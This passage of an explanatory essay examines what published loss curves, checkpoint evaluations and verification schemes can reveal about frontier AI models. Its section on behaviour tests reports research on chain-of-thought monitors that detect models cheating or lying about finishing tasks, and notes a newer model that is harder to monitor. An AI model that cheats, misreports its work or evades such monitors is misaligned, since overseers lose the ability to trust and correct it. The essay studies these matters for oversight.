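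A lab that fits its own private losses faces the same problem, so the problem doesn't show that outsiders are uniquely bad at forecasting. But it is a reason to publish the losses as well as the fitted curve, because readers with only the curve would have one of many possible answers and no way to find the others.

Of the four datasets, one came from Meta's Llama 3, one from Marin and one from Apple. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) had released the Apple data, which covers losses and test results from 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion weights. The fourth was the Chinchilla data, in the version Epoch AI had recovered from the chart. Mlodozeniec and Frei used this reconstruction even though they did their work at Google DeepMind, which ran the original experiments.

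The formula may also change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes raising the sum of the two penalties to a further power, so that they interact. On Farseer, a public collection of runs, the new formula's error on distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's when the researchers fitted it to a sparse, L-shaped selection of the runs, but only slightly smaller when they used the full collection. Researchers can settle disputes like this with old data, so a table of losses stays useful after they stop using the formula first fitted to it.

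### Measuring progress across developers

Losses from different developers can show how fast training methods are improving if everyone measures them on the same text. For years researchers routinely reported perplexity on two standard collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) gathers these results for models from 2012 to 2023. It modifies the Chinchilla formula so that each weight and each token counts for more in later years, and estimates the rate of increase.

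The researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had. They found more than 400 models but could use only about 231, because the rest lacked information the formula requires, such as the number of weights or the amount of training text.

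Later work has challenged the 22,000-fold figure. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and could account for less than a tenfold saving in compute. Most of the innovations individually saved less than half the compute. The main exception was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

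When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the size of models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold saving in compute. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and Chinchilla's advice about balancing model size and the amount of training text. A single halving time is therefore misleading, because developers with little compute gained far less than those with a lot. A weakness of this estimate is that it extrapolates from transformers with at most 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's argument that Ho and colleagues overstated progress, perhaps by a factor of ten, because the models with better methods tended to be the ones with more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that the earlier estimates may not have measured what people thought, and adds that better data might account for most of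 the gains.

In September 2026 two researchers outside the labs tried to separate the effect of better data from everything else. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At their largest scale, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. They had to compare scores on easy tests, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

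Their largest training run used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, while Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as many in 2022, and they warn that the result might not hold for big models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so clean data may help them more than it helps large ones. Many changes to model design exist mainly to keep very large runs from failing, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit.

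If labs published final losses on a fixed text along with the compute used, outsiders could see how fast data and methods together were improving at the largest scales. But to separate the effect of data from that of methods, they would also need losses from the labs' internal comparisons, in which researchers change one thing at a time.

### Questions that need the weights

A loss figure can't show how a model would respond to further training. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of Ai2's small OLMo-1B model and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive, so fine-tuning did more damage to the model's existing abilities. Someone with only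 the loss curve would have seen the loss still falling slowly and concluded that the later checkpoint was the better one to start from.

Loss is an average, so it also hides rare events. A model can memorise somebody's phone number without any visible effect on its loss. In 2023 Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI studied which passages the Pythia models had memorised. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. They hoped to use a smaller model or an early checkpoint to predict which passages the finished large model would memorise, so that a developer could remove private information in time. But the smaller models and early checkpoints missed many of the passages that the largest model memorised. The study also needed the training text, and *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field,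 mentions that Pythia came with tools for rebuilding the exact sequence of data used to train each model.

Loss curves are even less able to support research on a model's internal mechanisms. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, through Pythia's training. They found that the components doing a particular job sometimes changed while the overall procedure stayed the same, a change that can't be detected from the loss.

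A lab could do some of this itself and publish the results, such as how much its checkpoints had memorised, but this only works for questions somebody has already thought of. Springer's result was a surprise, and a lab that measured only what it expected to matter might never have looked for it.

### What a curve needs to come with

Even papers about scaling often leave out what others would need to check their results. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 such papers. Forty described how the models were trained, 29 described how they were evaluated, and only 17 supplied the scores or checkpoints. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted weights or compute. These details can change the result. For one dataset, Li and colleagues got a substantially different scaling law when they left the embeddings (the part of a model that turns tokens into lists of numbers) out of the weight count.

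How much outsiders could do with a frontier lab's losses would depend on what it published with them:

| Published with the losses | What outsiders could estimate |
|---|---|
| Dates | How fast one developer's losses are falling |
| Compute, relative to one of the developer's own models | How steeply loss falls as compute grows |
| Compute in absolute terms | How much compute the developer needs to reach a given loss |
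| Number of weights and training tokens for many runs | The full formula, and whether the developer balanced size and text well |
| Loss throughout a run, with the learning-rate schedule | A forecast of the final loss |

Every row also depends on knowing the test text and whether it was held out from training, and a within-run curve needs notes on any smoothing, restarts or changes of data. The weight count needs a definition too, since many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Marin's largest model uses about 23 billion of its 535 billion weights per token, and an analyst who put the wrong count into the formula would get a meaningless result.

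Even with a complete record of one run, an analyst can estimate only the sum of E and A/Nᵃ, because the number of weights stays the same throughout the run and both terms are therefore constant. Separating them requires runs of several sizes that share the same design and data. A lab that published only the curve of its largest run would therefore reveal how much the model gained from more text, but not how much it would gain from being bigger.

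The OpenAI and Anthropic records from late 2026 give only one loss per model, and each company may have changed the design, the data and the amount of compute between models. Even if the losses were plotted against compute, they wouldn't produce a clean scaling law, because each drop would reflect both bigger runs and better methods.

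## What evaluations of checkpoints add

An average loss can hide a big change in a particular skill, just as it can hide a memorised phone number. Suppose that one token in 10,000 of the test text depends on being able to answer chemistry questions, and that over a stretch of training the model's probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by about 4.5, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00045, too little to notice on a chart. On a test of only chemistry questions, the same model would go from getting nearly every question wrong to getting nearly every question right.

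By running the same tests on successive checkpoints, developers can see roughly when a skill appeared and how quickly it improved. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 included no such test results.

### How closely skills follow loss

Loss and test scores move together when a developer keeps everything else the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion weights on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on each one. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly, provided their losses were equal. Another 28 models trained from scratch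 showed the same pattern.

On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and two sets of school maths problems, one in English and another in Chinese. On these four, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. Before that point, MMLU scores stayed near 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

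Researchers had been arguing about such jumps for two years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Critics replied that the jumps came from all-or-nothing marking. A model may assign steadily more probability to the right answer, but it gets no credit until that answer becomes more likely than the alternatives, and then it gets full marks.

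Du and colleagues tested this objection on the two exams with measures that give partial credit. The average probability of the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities for all the options, was no better than uniform guessing until then. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

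If a lab published losses and test scores for the same checkpoints, outsiders could work out how the two are related for that lab's models. Du and colleagues did this with Meta's LLaMA by reading both sets of numbers off the charts in Meta's paper. Most of the points for the four model sizes fell on one curve, but early in training the largest model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. The researchers suspected that Meta had smoothed its curves, but they couldn't check without the checkpoints.

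The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models with the same vocabulary and training text as the ones Du and colleagues trained. They also didn't test designs that use only some of their weights for each token, as Marin's largest model does. The more serious problem for safety is that a conversion chart can't show a threshold that no model has crossed yet. If a dangerous skill appears at a loss of 1.5, a lab whose best model is at 1.6 won't see it in its past scores.

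### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in scoring that makes test results hard to predict. They ran multiple-choice tests on five families of models, including 13 of Amber's checkpoints, and measured how closely the result on each question correlated with training compute. On a set of school science questions, the probability a model gave to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the answer options added up to 1, that share fell to 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

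The cause is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answers. Here is a made-up question with four options, put to two checkpoints from the same run:

| Checkpoint | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Correct |
| Later | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Wrong |

The penalty on the right answer fell from 1.20 to 0.92, so the later checkpoint is better by the measure used in training. But it now gives one of the wrong answers a higher probability than the right one, so it loses the mark. To predict the mark, a forecaster would need to know how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers, and the loss doesn't contain that information. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these reversals don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong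 answer to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one.

Average scores have nevertheless turned out to be fairly predictable. In December 2025 Krajewski and colleagues at Apple skipped loss altogether and fitted a formula that goes straight from compute to the score on each test:

−ln Q = A/Cᵃ

Q is the score, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. C is the training compute, and A and a are constants for that test. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged about 2 percentage points over 12 tests but reached 5.6 points on school maths problems. They argue that predicting the loss first and then converting it into a score gives worse results, because the errors of the two steps compound.

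This is consistent with the work on individual questions, since a test's average can rise smoothly while the answers to many of its questions switch between right and wrong. But Krajewski and colleagues left out of the fit any run that scored within 5 points of chance, because those scores were too erratic. A lab can therefore use their formula to estimate how fast a skill will improve once it is visible, but the formula is much less useful for predicting when the skill will first appear, so the lab has to keep testing to find that out.

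### Noise between checkpoints

Some of the movement in a series of checkpoint scores is random. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights. Scores on the harder set of school science questions spanned 1.7 percentage points, even though the models had almost finished learning. A one-point drop between neighbouring checkpoints would therefore be no reason to think that anything had gone wrong.

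Researchers usually measure this kind of noise by training the same model several times, which no lab would do with a frontier model. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 small models to see whether another method needed less compute. They found that when a test's scores varied a lot between training runs, they also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run. A lab could therefore estimate its margin of error from checkpoints it already has, and publish the estimate with the scores.

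Heineman and colleagues also tried replacing the percentage of correct answers with the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte. On a set of short programming problems, the ratio of the spread in scores between models to the random variation within one run rose from 2.0 to 41.8. When they used models with 150 million weights to predict which of two larger models would do better on those problems, they were right 95% of the time instead of 68%. The improvement makes sense given what Schaeffer and colleagues found, since the new measure ignores the wrong answers. For the same reason, though, the measure shows only that a model is getting closer to a skill, not whether it can already do the task, so labs would need to publish both measures.

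Scores from unfinished models are informative despite the noise. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Ai2 project, tested whether small models could show which of two collections of text would produce the better billion-weight model. The project trained 1,050 models, covering 25 collections, 14 sizes and three random starting points. Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the better collection about 80% of the time. Checkpoints from partway through a run were as useful for this as finished models that had used the same amount of compute. But scores from repeat runs of the largest models on the same text had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests, so a small gap between two labs' scores may be due to chance alone.

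### When a low score means a poor test

The biggest difficulty with checkpoint evaluations is that a model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned to follow instructions. If a tester gives it a hard maths problem, it may write another problem instead of an answer, because exam papers list one problem after another. A low score could mean that the model lacks the skill or that the tester failed to draw it out, an ambiguity researchers call the elicitation problem.

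In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined about 5,000 existing sets of test results with more than 2,000 new ones, and estimated the score that only about one post-trained model in 50 exceeds at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, a little under twice what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, that score was 54% on hard maths problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. Models straight from pretraining came close to the best post-trained models on tests of knowledge, but fell far short on maths and on following instructions. Their scores also rose much less steadily with compute than the best post-trained scores did, and some scored lower than pretrained models that had used less compute.

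A raw checkpoint's score is therefore probably a decent guide to whether a model has memorised hazardous facts, but a poor one to whether it could carry out a long task such as breaking into a network. Even a careful test's results can become outdated. For a given amount of compute, the best maths scores kept rising from one period to the next as developers improved their methods, so a lab might get more out of an old checkpoint a year later.

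Testers can bring out more of a checkpoint's abilities by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, as Du and colleagues did for most of their tests. They can also fine-tune each checkpoint briefly before testing it, which takes more compute. Springer found that fine-tuning can do more damage after longer pretraining, so a later checkpoint could score lower without having lost any skill. A lab that publishes a score should therefore say how it prompted the checkpoint and whether it fine-tuned it first.

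A high score is good evidence that a model has a skill, but a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't. This matters more to someone who wants reassurance that a model is safe than to someone who follows progress in general.

### Tests for dangerous skills

Testers of dangerous skills want to know what a model could do for a determined user. Post-trained models often refuse such requests, so developers also test "helpful-only" versions, which haven't learned to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of companies' published tests, records the use of such versions, but in at least one case found no mention of fine-tuning for the specific task. Testing a helpful-only version without that fine-tuning avoids the refusals but could still underestimate the skill.

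Several companies mention testing more than one snapshot. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final candidate for release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions safety evaluations throughout training and an early snapshot given to outside testers, who checked how it handled requests it should refuse, but the card's results are for the final version unless it states otherwise. The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's o1 system card lists a near-final checkpoint and the release version. The two differed only by small changes in post-training, and OpenAI judged that its earlier results on severe risks still applied.

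These companies already do much of the work that publication would require, but they report mostly on the final version of a model, which suits customers because that is the version they will use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes in its entry on Anthropic that the company ran its final rounds of safety tests on the same version it released. But readers of these results can't tell whether a dangerous skill appeared in the last week of training or had been there for months while staff used the model internally.

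A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading developers, discusses how to decide which training runs need more extensive tests and which signs could give early warning of a new capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Published checkpoint scores would help external evaluators decide which checkpoints to ask for, though they wouldn't replace access.

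### Tests of behaviour

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it cheats on a task or lies about having finished it. Pretraining checkpoints are less useful for these tests, because a model acquires most of its habits as an assistant in post-training. A series of behaviour tests would need to concentrate on checkpoints from that stage.

OpenAI published part of such a series in December 2025. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments to measure how well one model, the monitor, could detect misbehaviour and other specified properties by reading another model's output. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of cases with the property that it caught by the share of cases without it that it correctly cleared.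 A perfect monitor scores 1, and a coin flip scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues chose this score because a model misbehaves at different rates at different points in training, which distorts more familiar measures. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad cases and clears 90% of harmless ones. If the model misbehaves half the time, 90% of the monitor's alarms are correct. If later training cuts misbehaviour to 5%, only 32% of the alarms are correct, although the monitor is as good as before. Their score is 0.81 both times. Any lab that publishes behaviour tests for a series of checkpoints will face this problem.

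OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports that monitoring became easier early in two large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. To study pretraining, the researchers trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of compute and gave each the same reinforcement learning tasks. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor. The researchers trained each model only once, and one in the middle of the range was well off the trend, possibly by chance.

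Later evidence has been less encouraging. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that monitoring doesn't always become easier early in reinforcement learning, and that the effect depends heavily on the training data. By September 2026, OpenAI had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that was harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that reading the model's reasoning was substantially less effective, and that OpenAI attributed this to greater capability rather than a change in design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Anyone still relying on the December study nine months later would have been too optimistic, which is a good argument for publishing these measurements for every major model.

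### A hazardous skill at 60% of a run

Suppose pretraining takes 100 days and the lab launches the model on day 160, after post-training. The lab tests a checkpoint every ten days, and each round of tests takes five days. On day 60 the model becomes able to do something hazardous, such as finding and exploiting serious flaws in widely used software. Briefly fine-tuning the day-60 checkpoint would reveal this skill, but prompting the raw checkpoints alone would not reveal it until day 90.

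A lab that fine-tunes its checkpoints gets a worrying result on day 65. One high score could be a fluke, so it waits for the next checkpoint, which confirms the result on day 75. It could save time by testing several neighbouring checkpoints at once. A lab that only prompts its checkpoints gets confirmation on day 105, after pretraining has ended. For the 30 days in between, the second lab has a more dangerous model than it realises and may be guarding the weights too lightly.

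The table shows when each party would learn about the skill. The dates for the regulator and the public apply to a lab that fine-tunes its checkpoints.

| Who | How they find out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Tests on fine-tuned checkpoints | Day 75 |
| Lab | Tests on raw checkpoints | Day 105 |
| Regulator | Confidential report within three days of confirmation | Day 78 |
| Public | Loss curve, published live | Never |
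| Public | Test scores, published on confirmation | Day 75 |
| Public | Test scores in a system card at launch | Day 160 |
| Public | Test scores, published 90 days after confirmation | Day 165 |

The loss curve would keep falling smoothly through day 60. With a 90-day delay, the public would get the scores five days after launch, so a rule that allows a delay should also require publication by launch. The regulator would learn the scores 22 days before pretraining ended, early enough to ask whether the lab was following its own safety policy, and the lab would not have to tell potential thieves that the weights had become more valuable.

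Live publication could also mislead people. If the lab tested its raw checkpoints only by prompting them, the public would see reassuring scores for days 60, 70 and 80 even though the model already had the skill. Scores from weak tests could be worse than no scores if people treated them as evidence of safety.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that the unreleased model might have reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. It announced this 11 days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), 16 days before it published the system card on 3 September. In the announcement, OpenAI gave only the category. It didn't include test scores, say when in training the skill had appeared, or mention notifying any government. OpenAI also said that it had paused reinforcement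 learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A rule that covered only pretraining checkpoints would not have applied to reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused.

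## Whether published figures can be compared and trusted

Even if OpenAI had published Astra's losses or test scores in August, outsiders would have struggled to compare them with another lab's and could not have verified them independently.

Directly comparing the losses in the late 2026 charts can be misleading because each lab used its own data and units. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic gave a final loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and OpenAI gave 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This gap does not show that Anthropic is far ahead at predicting text. Kaplan told readers to compare only the shapes of the two curves, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

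### How the tokenizer changes the loss

Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can include longer tokens, so it usually splits the same text into fewer of them. Since loss is averaged per token, changing the number of tokens changes the loss, even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well.

Suppose two models read the same text of 1,000,000 bytes. (A byte holds one letter of ordinary English.) Each model's penalties add up to 200,000 nats, the unit for penalties calculated with natural logarithms. The models are therefore equally good at predicting this text, but their tokenizers differ:

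| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2.5 |
| Number of tokens | 250,000 | 400,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 1.65 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The last row removes the effect of the tokenizer by dividing the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = total penalty in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Both models score 200,000 / 693,000, or about 0.29 bits per byte. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so either model could in principle compress this text to under 4% of its original size.

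On the day OpenAI published its figures, Davidmanheim objected that per-token losses would make Anthropic's models look significantly closer to any fixed bar than OpenAI's. In the example, if the bar were a loss of 0.45, Model B would seem to be 0.05 away and Model A 0.35. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard. Davidmanheim answered that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why its rule needs adjusting.

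The OpenAI employees are right about the arithmetic. The usual calculation of bits per byte counts only one of the many ways a tokenizer could split the same text, but when Nadezhda Chirkova and colleagues measured the resulting error in 2023, it was at most 0.5% in most cases. The main obstacle is that outsiders can't make the adjustment to bits per byte unless the lab publishes the total penalty or the average number of bytes per token on its test text.

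A change of tokenizer can also distort comparisons within one lab's record. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens on the test code, a loss of 0.90 would rise by nearly 0.03 with no change in the quality of the predictions. Cotra and Denain put the chart's average fall between 2022 and early 2026 at about 0.022 a year, so an uncorrected change of that size could have hidden more than a year of progress.

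### Different texts and different training

Two models' bits per byte are comparable only if both models are tested on the same text. Anthropic can't test its models on OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI shares it, and even then OpenAI's models might have an advantage from training on other files by the same programmers.

The text also affects the shape of the curve, because the amount of loss that no model can remove differs from text to text. Suppose a better model halves the avoidable loss, from 0.20 to 0.10. On a text with an unavoidable loss of 0.60, the total falls from 0.80 to 0.70, or about 13%. On a text with an unavoidable loss of 0.10, it falls from 0.30 to 0.20, or 33%. Kaplan's advice to compare shapes is therefore safe for questions such as whether both labs sped up in 2026, but not for which one sped up more.

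Labs' losses can also differ because they train on different amounts of code. For the same amount of training, a lab that uses more code will usually get a lower loss on code and a higher loss on prose. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to use as an example of the unglamorous work behind better pretraining. A chart based only on code could make a decision to use more of it look like a general improvement.

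*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) examines how fast open models' abilities grow when their perplexity stays the same. The rate was much the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or a mixture of pretraining data. The choice of text may therefore not matter much for broad trends across many models, but it could still change which of two closely matched models looks better.

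Labs could report loss separately for many kinds of text instead of relying on a single text. Paloma, the benchmark Marin used for its forecast, covers 546 domains of English and code, from individual Reddit communities to individual programming languages. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and others (2023) built it because they doubted that loss on one collection of text would predict loss on others. They trained six models, each with a billion weights, on different collections under the same conditions. The models trained only on scraped web pages performed unevenly across the domains, which an average would have hidden.

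### Contamination

Sometimes part of the test text, or a close copy of it, ends up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then predict those passages from memory, which lowers its loss. If 2% of a test text has leaked and the model has memorised that part perfectly, a loss of 0.80 becomes 0.784. At the pre-2026 pace shown in OpenAI's chart, a drop of that size would take nearly nine months.

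Contamination has made test losses unusable before. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI left out four standard perplexity tests based on Wikipedia because the training data contained all of them, and a fifth because of heavy overlap. It had tried to remove test material from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

Private test text, such as a company's own code, is unlikely to have leaked to rivals. But the company's own models can still learn from near-copies of it, since programmers often reuse code. A lab should call test text "held-out" only if it has searched the training data for near-copies as well as the test files themselves, and it should say how it searched.

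### Formatting and the moment of measurement

The format of the test data can noticeably affect a model's measured performance. Older test collections contained traces of earlier processing, such as spaces before punctuation and a placeholder for rare words, which rarely occur in ordinary web text. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-2 in 2019, it used reversible programs to remove most of these traces, and the same model's perplexity improved by 2.5 to 5 points. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that current models' loss can also look worse if the test data is formatted differently from their training data.

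Loss also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. A model predicts the next line of a program better from all the earlier code than from only the last few lines, so two labs that cut the same files into pieces of different lengths will get different losses. Labs also need to say whether the learning rate had finished falling when they measured the loss.

Test scores have similar problems. Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to 机器之心, it tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configurations available to the public. This was reasonable, since Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's internal systems, but it favours Claude. Checkpoint evaluations would be harder to compare than these scores for finished models, because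 the labs would also have to match how they prompted or fine-tuned the unfinished models.

One model can have a lower loss than another and still be right less often, just as a checkpoint can reduce its penalty on a question and still be marked wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) traces this to a trade-off between confidence and accuracy. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at 80% of positions and 0.01 at the rest. Its loss is about 1.0. A more cautious model ranks the correct token first at only 75% of positions, giving it a probability of 0.6 there and 0.3 at the rest. Its loss is much lower, about 0.68, although it makes more mistakes.

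### What a lab can leave out

A lab can mislead readers with accurate figures by publishing only the runs that went well. OpenAI's chart has 13 models, and readers would need a list of every model the company had trained to know whether those 13 are representative.

How fast loss appears to fall also depends on whether models are dated by the end of pretraining or by release. Suppose a lab finishes pretraining one model in January 2025 and the next in January 2026, and the loss falls by 0.05 between them. If the lab releases the first model after six months and the second immediately, a chart using release dates shows the whole drop happening in half a year, which doubles the apparent pace. Cotra and Denain's trend for OpenAI uses release dates, so delays like this could affect it.

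The lab can also choose which test to report. Suppose it has 20 private test sets, and the measured improvement on each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The most flattering result will, on average, overstate the improvement by about 0.019. Small test sets make this worse because their results vary more by chance. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement.

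At present a lab mostly wants its loss to look low. A limit on how low loss may go would give it a reason to make its loss look high, so any check has to detect overstated losses as well as understated ones.

### A shared test on fresh text

An independent body could collect text that people wrote after the labs gathered their training data, and have every lab measure loss on it in bits per byte, with the same formatting and amount of context. This would resolve most of the mismatches and take the choice of test away from the labs.

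In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 open models on recently collected text, giving each the same amount of context. The better the models compressed the text, the higher their average benchmark scores, in an almost linear relationship with a correlation of about 0.95. The method is ready to use, but applying it to private models requires the labs' participation, because outsiders generally can't get the necessary probabilities from a private model before its post-training.

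The organisers would need fresh text for each round, because a lab that had seen the test could train on it. One month's text might be easier to predict than another's, so labs would have to keep their old models and rerun them on each new test. Models with more recent training data would also have an advantage on text about recent events, though including code and fiction as well as news would reduce it. A growing amount of text comes from AI models, and a model may be unusually good at predicting text from its own developer's models. The organisers would have to screen for AI-generated text, which is difficult.

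A shared test also doesn't show that a lab reported its result honestly.

### Measurement by a third party

An outside evaluator could run the test instead. The simplest way is to bring the text to the lab, watch the lab's software process it and publish the total penalty. The weights would stay at the lab. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, so evaluators may soon have the access they need.

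An evaluator could do a partial check from outside the lab. It would send the lab thousands of passages, each cut off at a random point, and ask for the probability of every possible next token. The lab must divide a total probability of 1 among the tokens before it knows which is correct, so it can't make its predictions look better by lying about them. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2, 10,000 passages would give the average loss with a standard error of 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 160,000 passages, which is still a small job for a frontier lab.

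This check can't detect a lab that overstates its loss, which is easy to do by spreading probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. A lab could also answer with a different model from the one it claims to be testing. To prevent that, an evaluator inside the lab could record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if any weight changes. The lab could publish the hash without revealing anything useful about the weights, and a later inspector could use it to confirm that the model was the same.

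Third-party measurement is technically easy and gives good evidence, but only about the models the lab lets the evaluator test.

### Figures committed to in advance

Before a large run, a lab could follow Marin's example and announce which test it would use, when it would measure the loss and what result it expected. A lab that wanted to keep its forecast secret could publish a hash of it before the run and release the text afterward, so that readers could check that the two matched. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-4, readers could verify when it made its forecast.

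There is some evidence from medicine that advance commitments change what gets reported. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began registering their main outcome in advance, 17 showed a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, two did. Other things had also changed, including the quality of existing treatments, but selective reporting very likely contributed to the difference.

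A hash alone doesn't stop a lab from publishing hashes of ten different forecasts and revealing only the one that came closest. Preventing this requires a public register with one entry per run, including runs that the lab later abandons. A commitment also doesn't show that the final figure is true. But it costs almost nothing, needs no new technology and directly limits the choice of dates and tests, so labs have little excuse for not doing it.

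### Checking the training record

The most ambitious approach is to verify the training itself. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps its checkpoints, its settings and a record of the data used at each step. A verifier picks some stretches of the run, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The scheme is intended to make faking a consistent chain of checkpoints at least as much work as training the model.

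Having a verifier repeat parts of the training is the remedy best suited to a within-run loss curve, because the verifier can measure the loss at each checkpoint and check that the checkpoints belong to one run. If a developer has faked 10% of the stretches of training, a verifier who tests ten at random has a 35% chance of missing the fraud, and one who tests 44 has about a 1% chance. But if each stretch is a thousandth of a run that took 10²⁶ operations, repeating 44 of them takes 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than seven times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The verifier also needs access to the weights and the training data, which the lab wants to protect.

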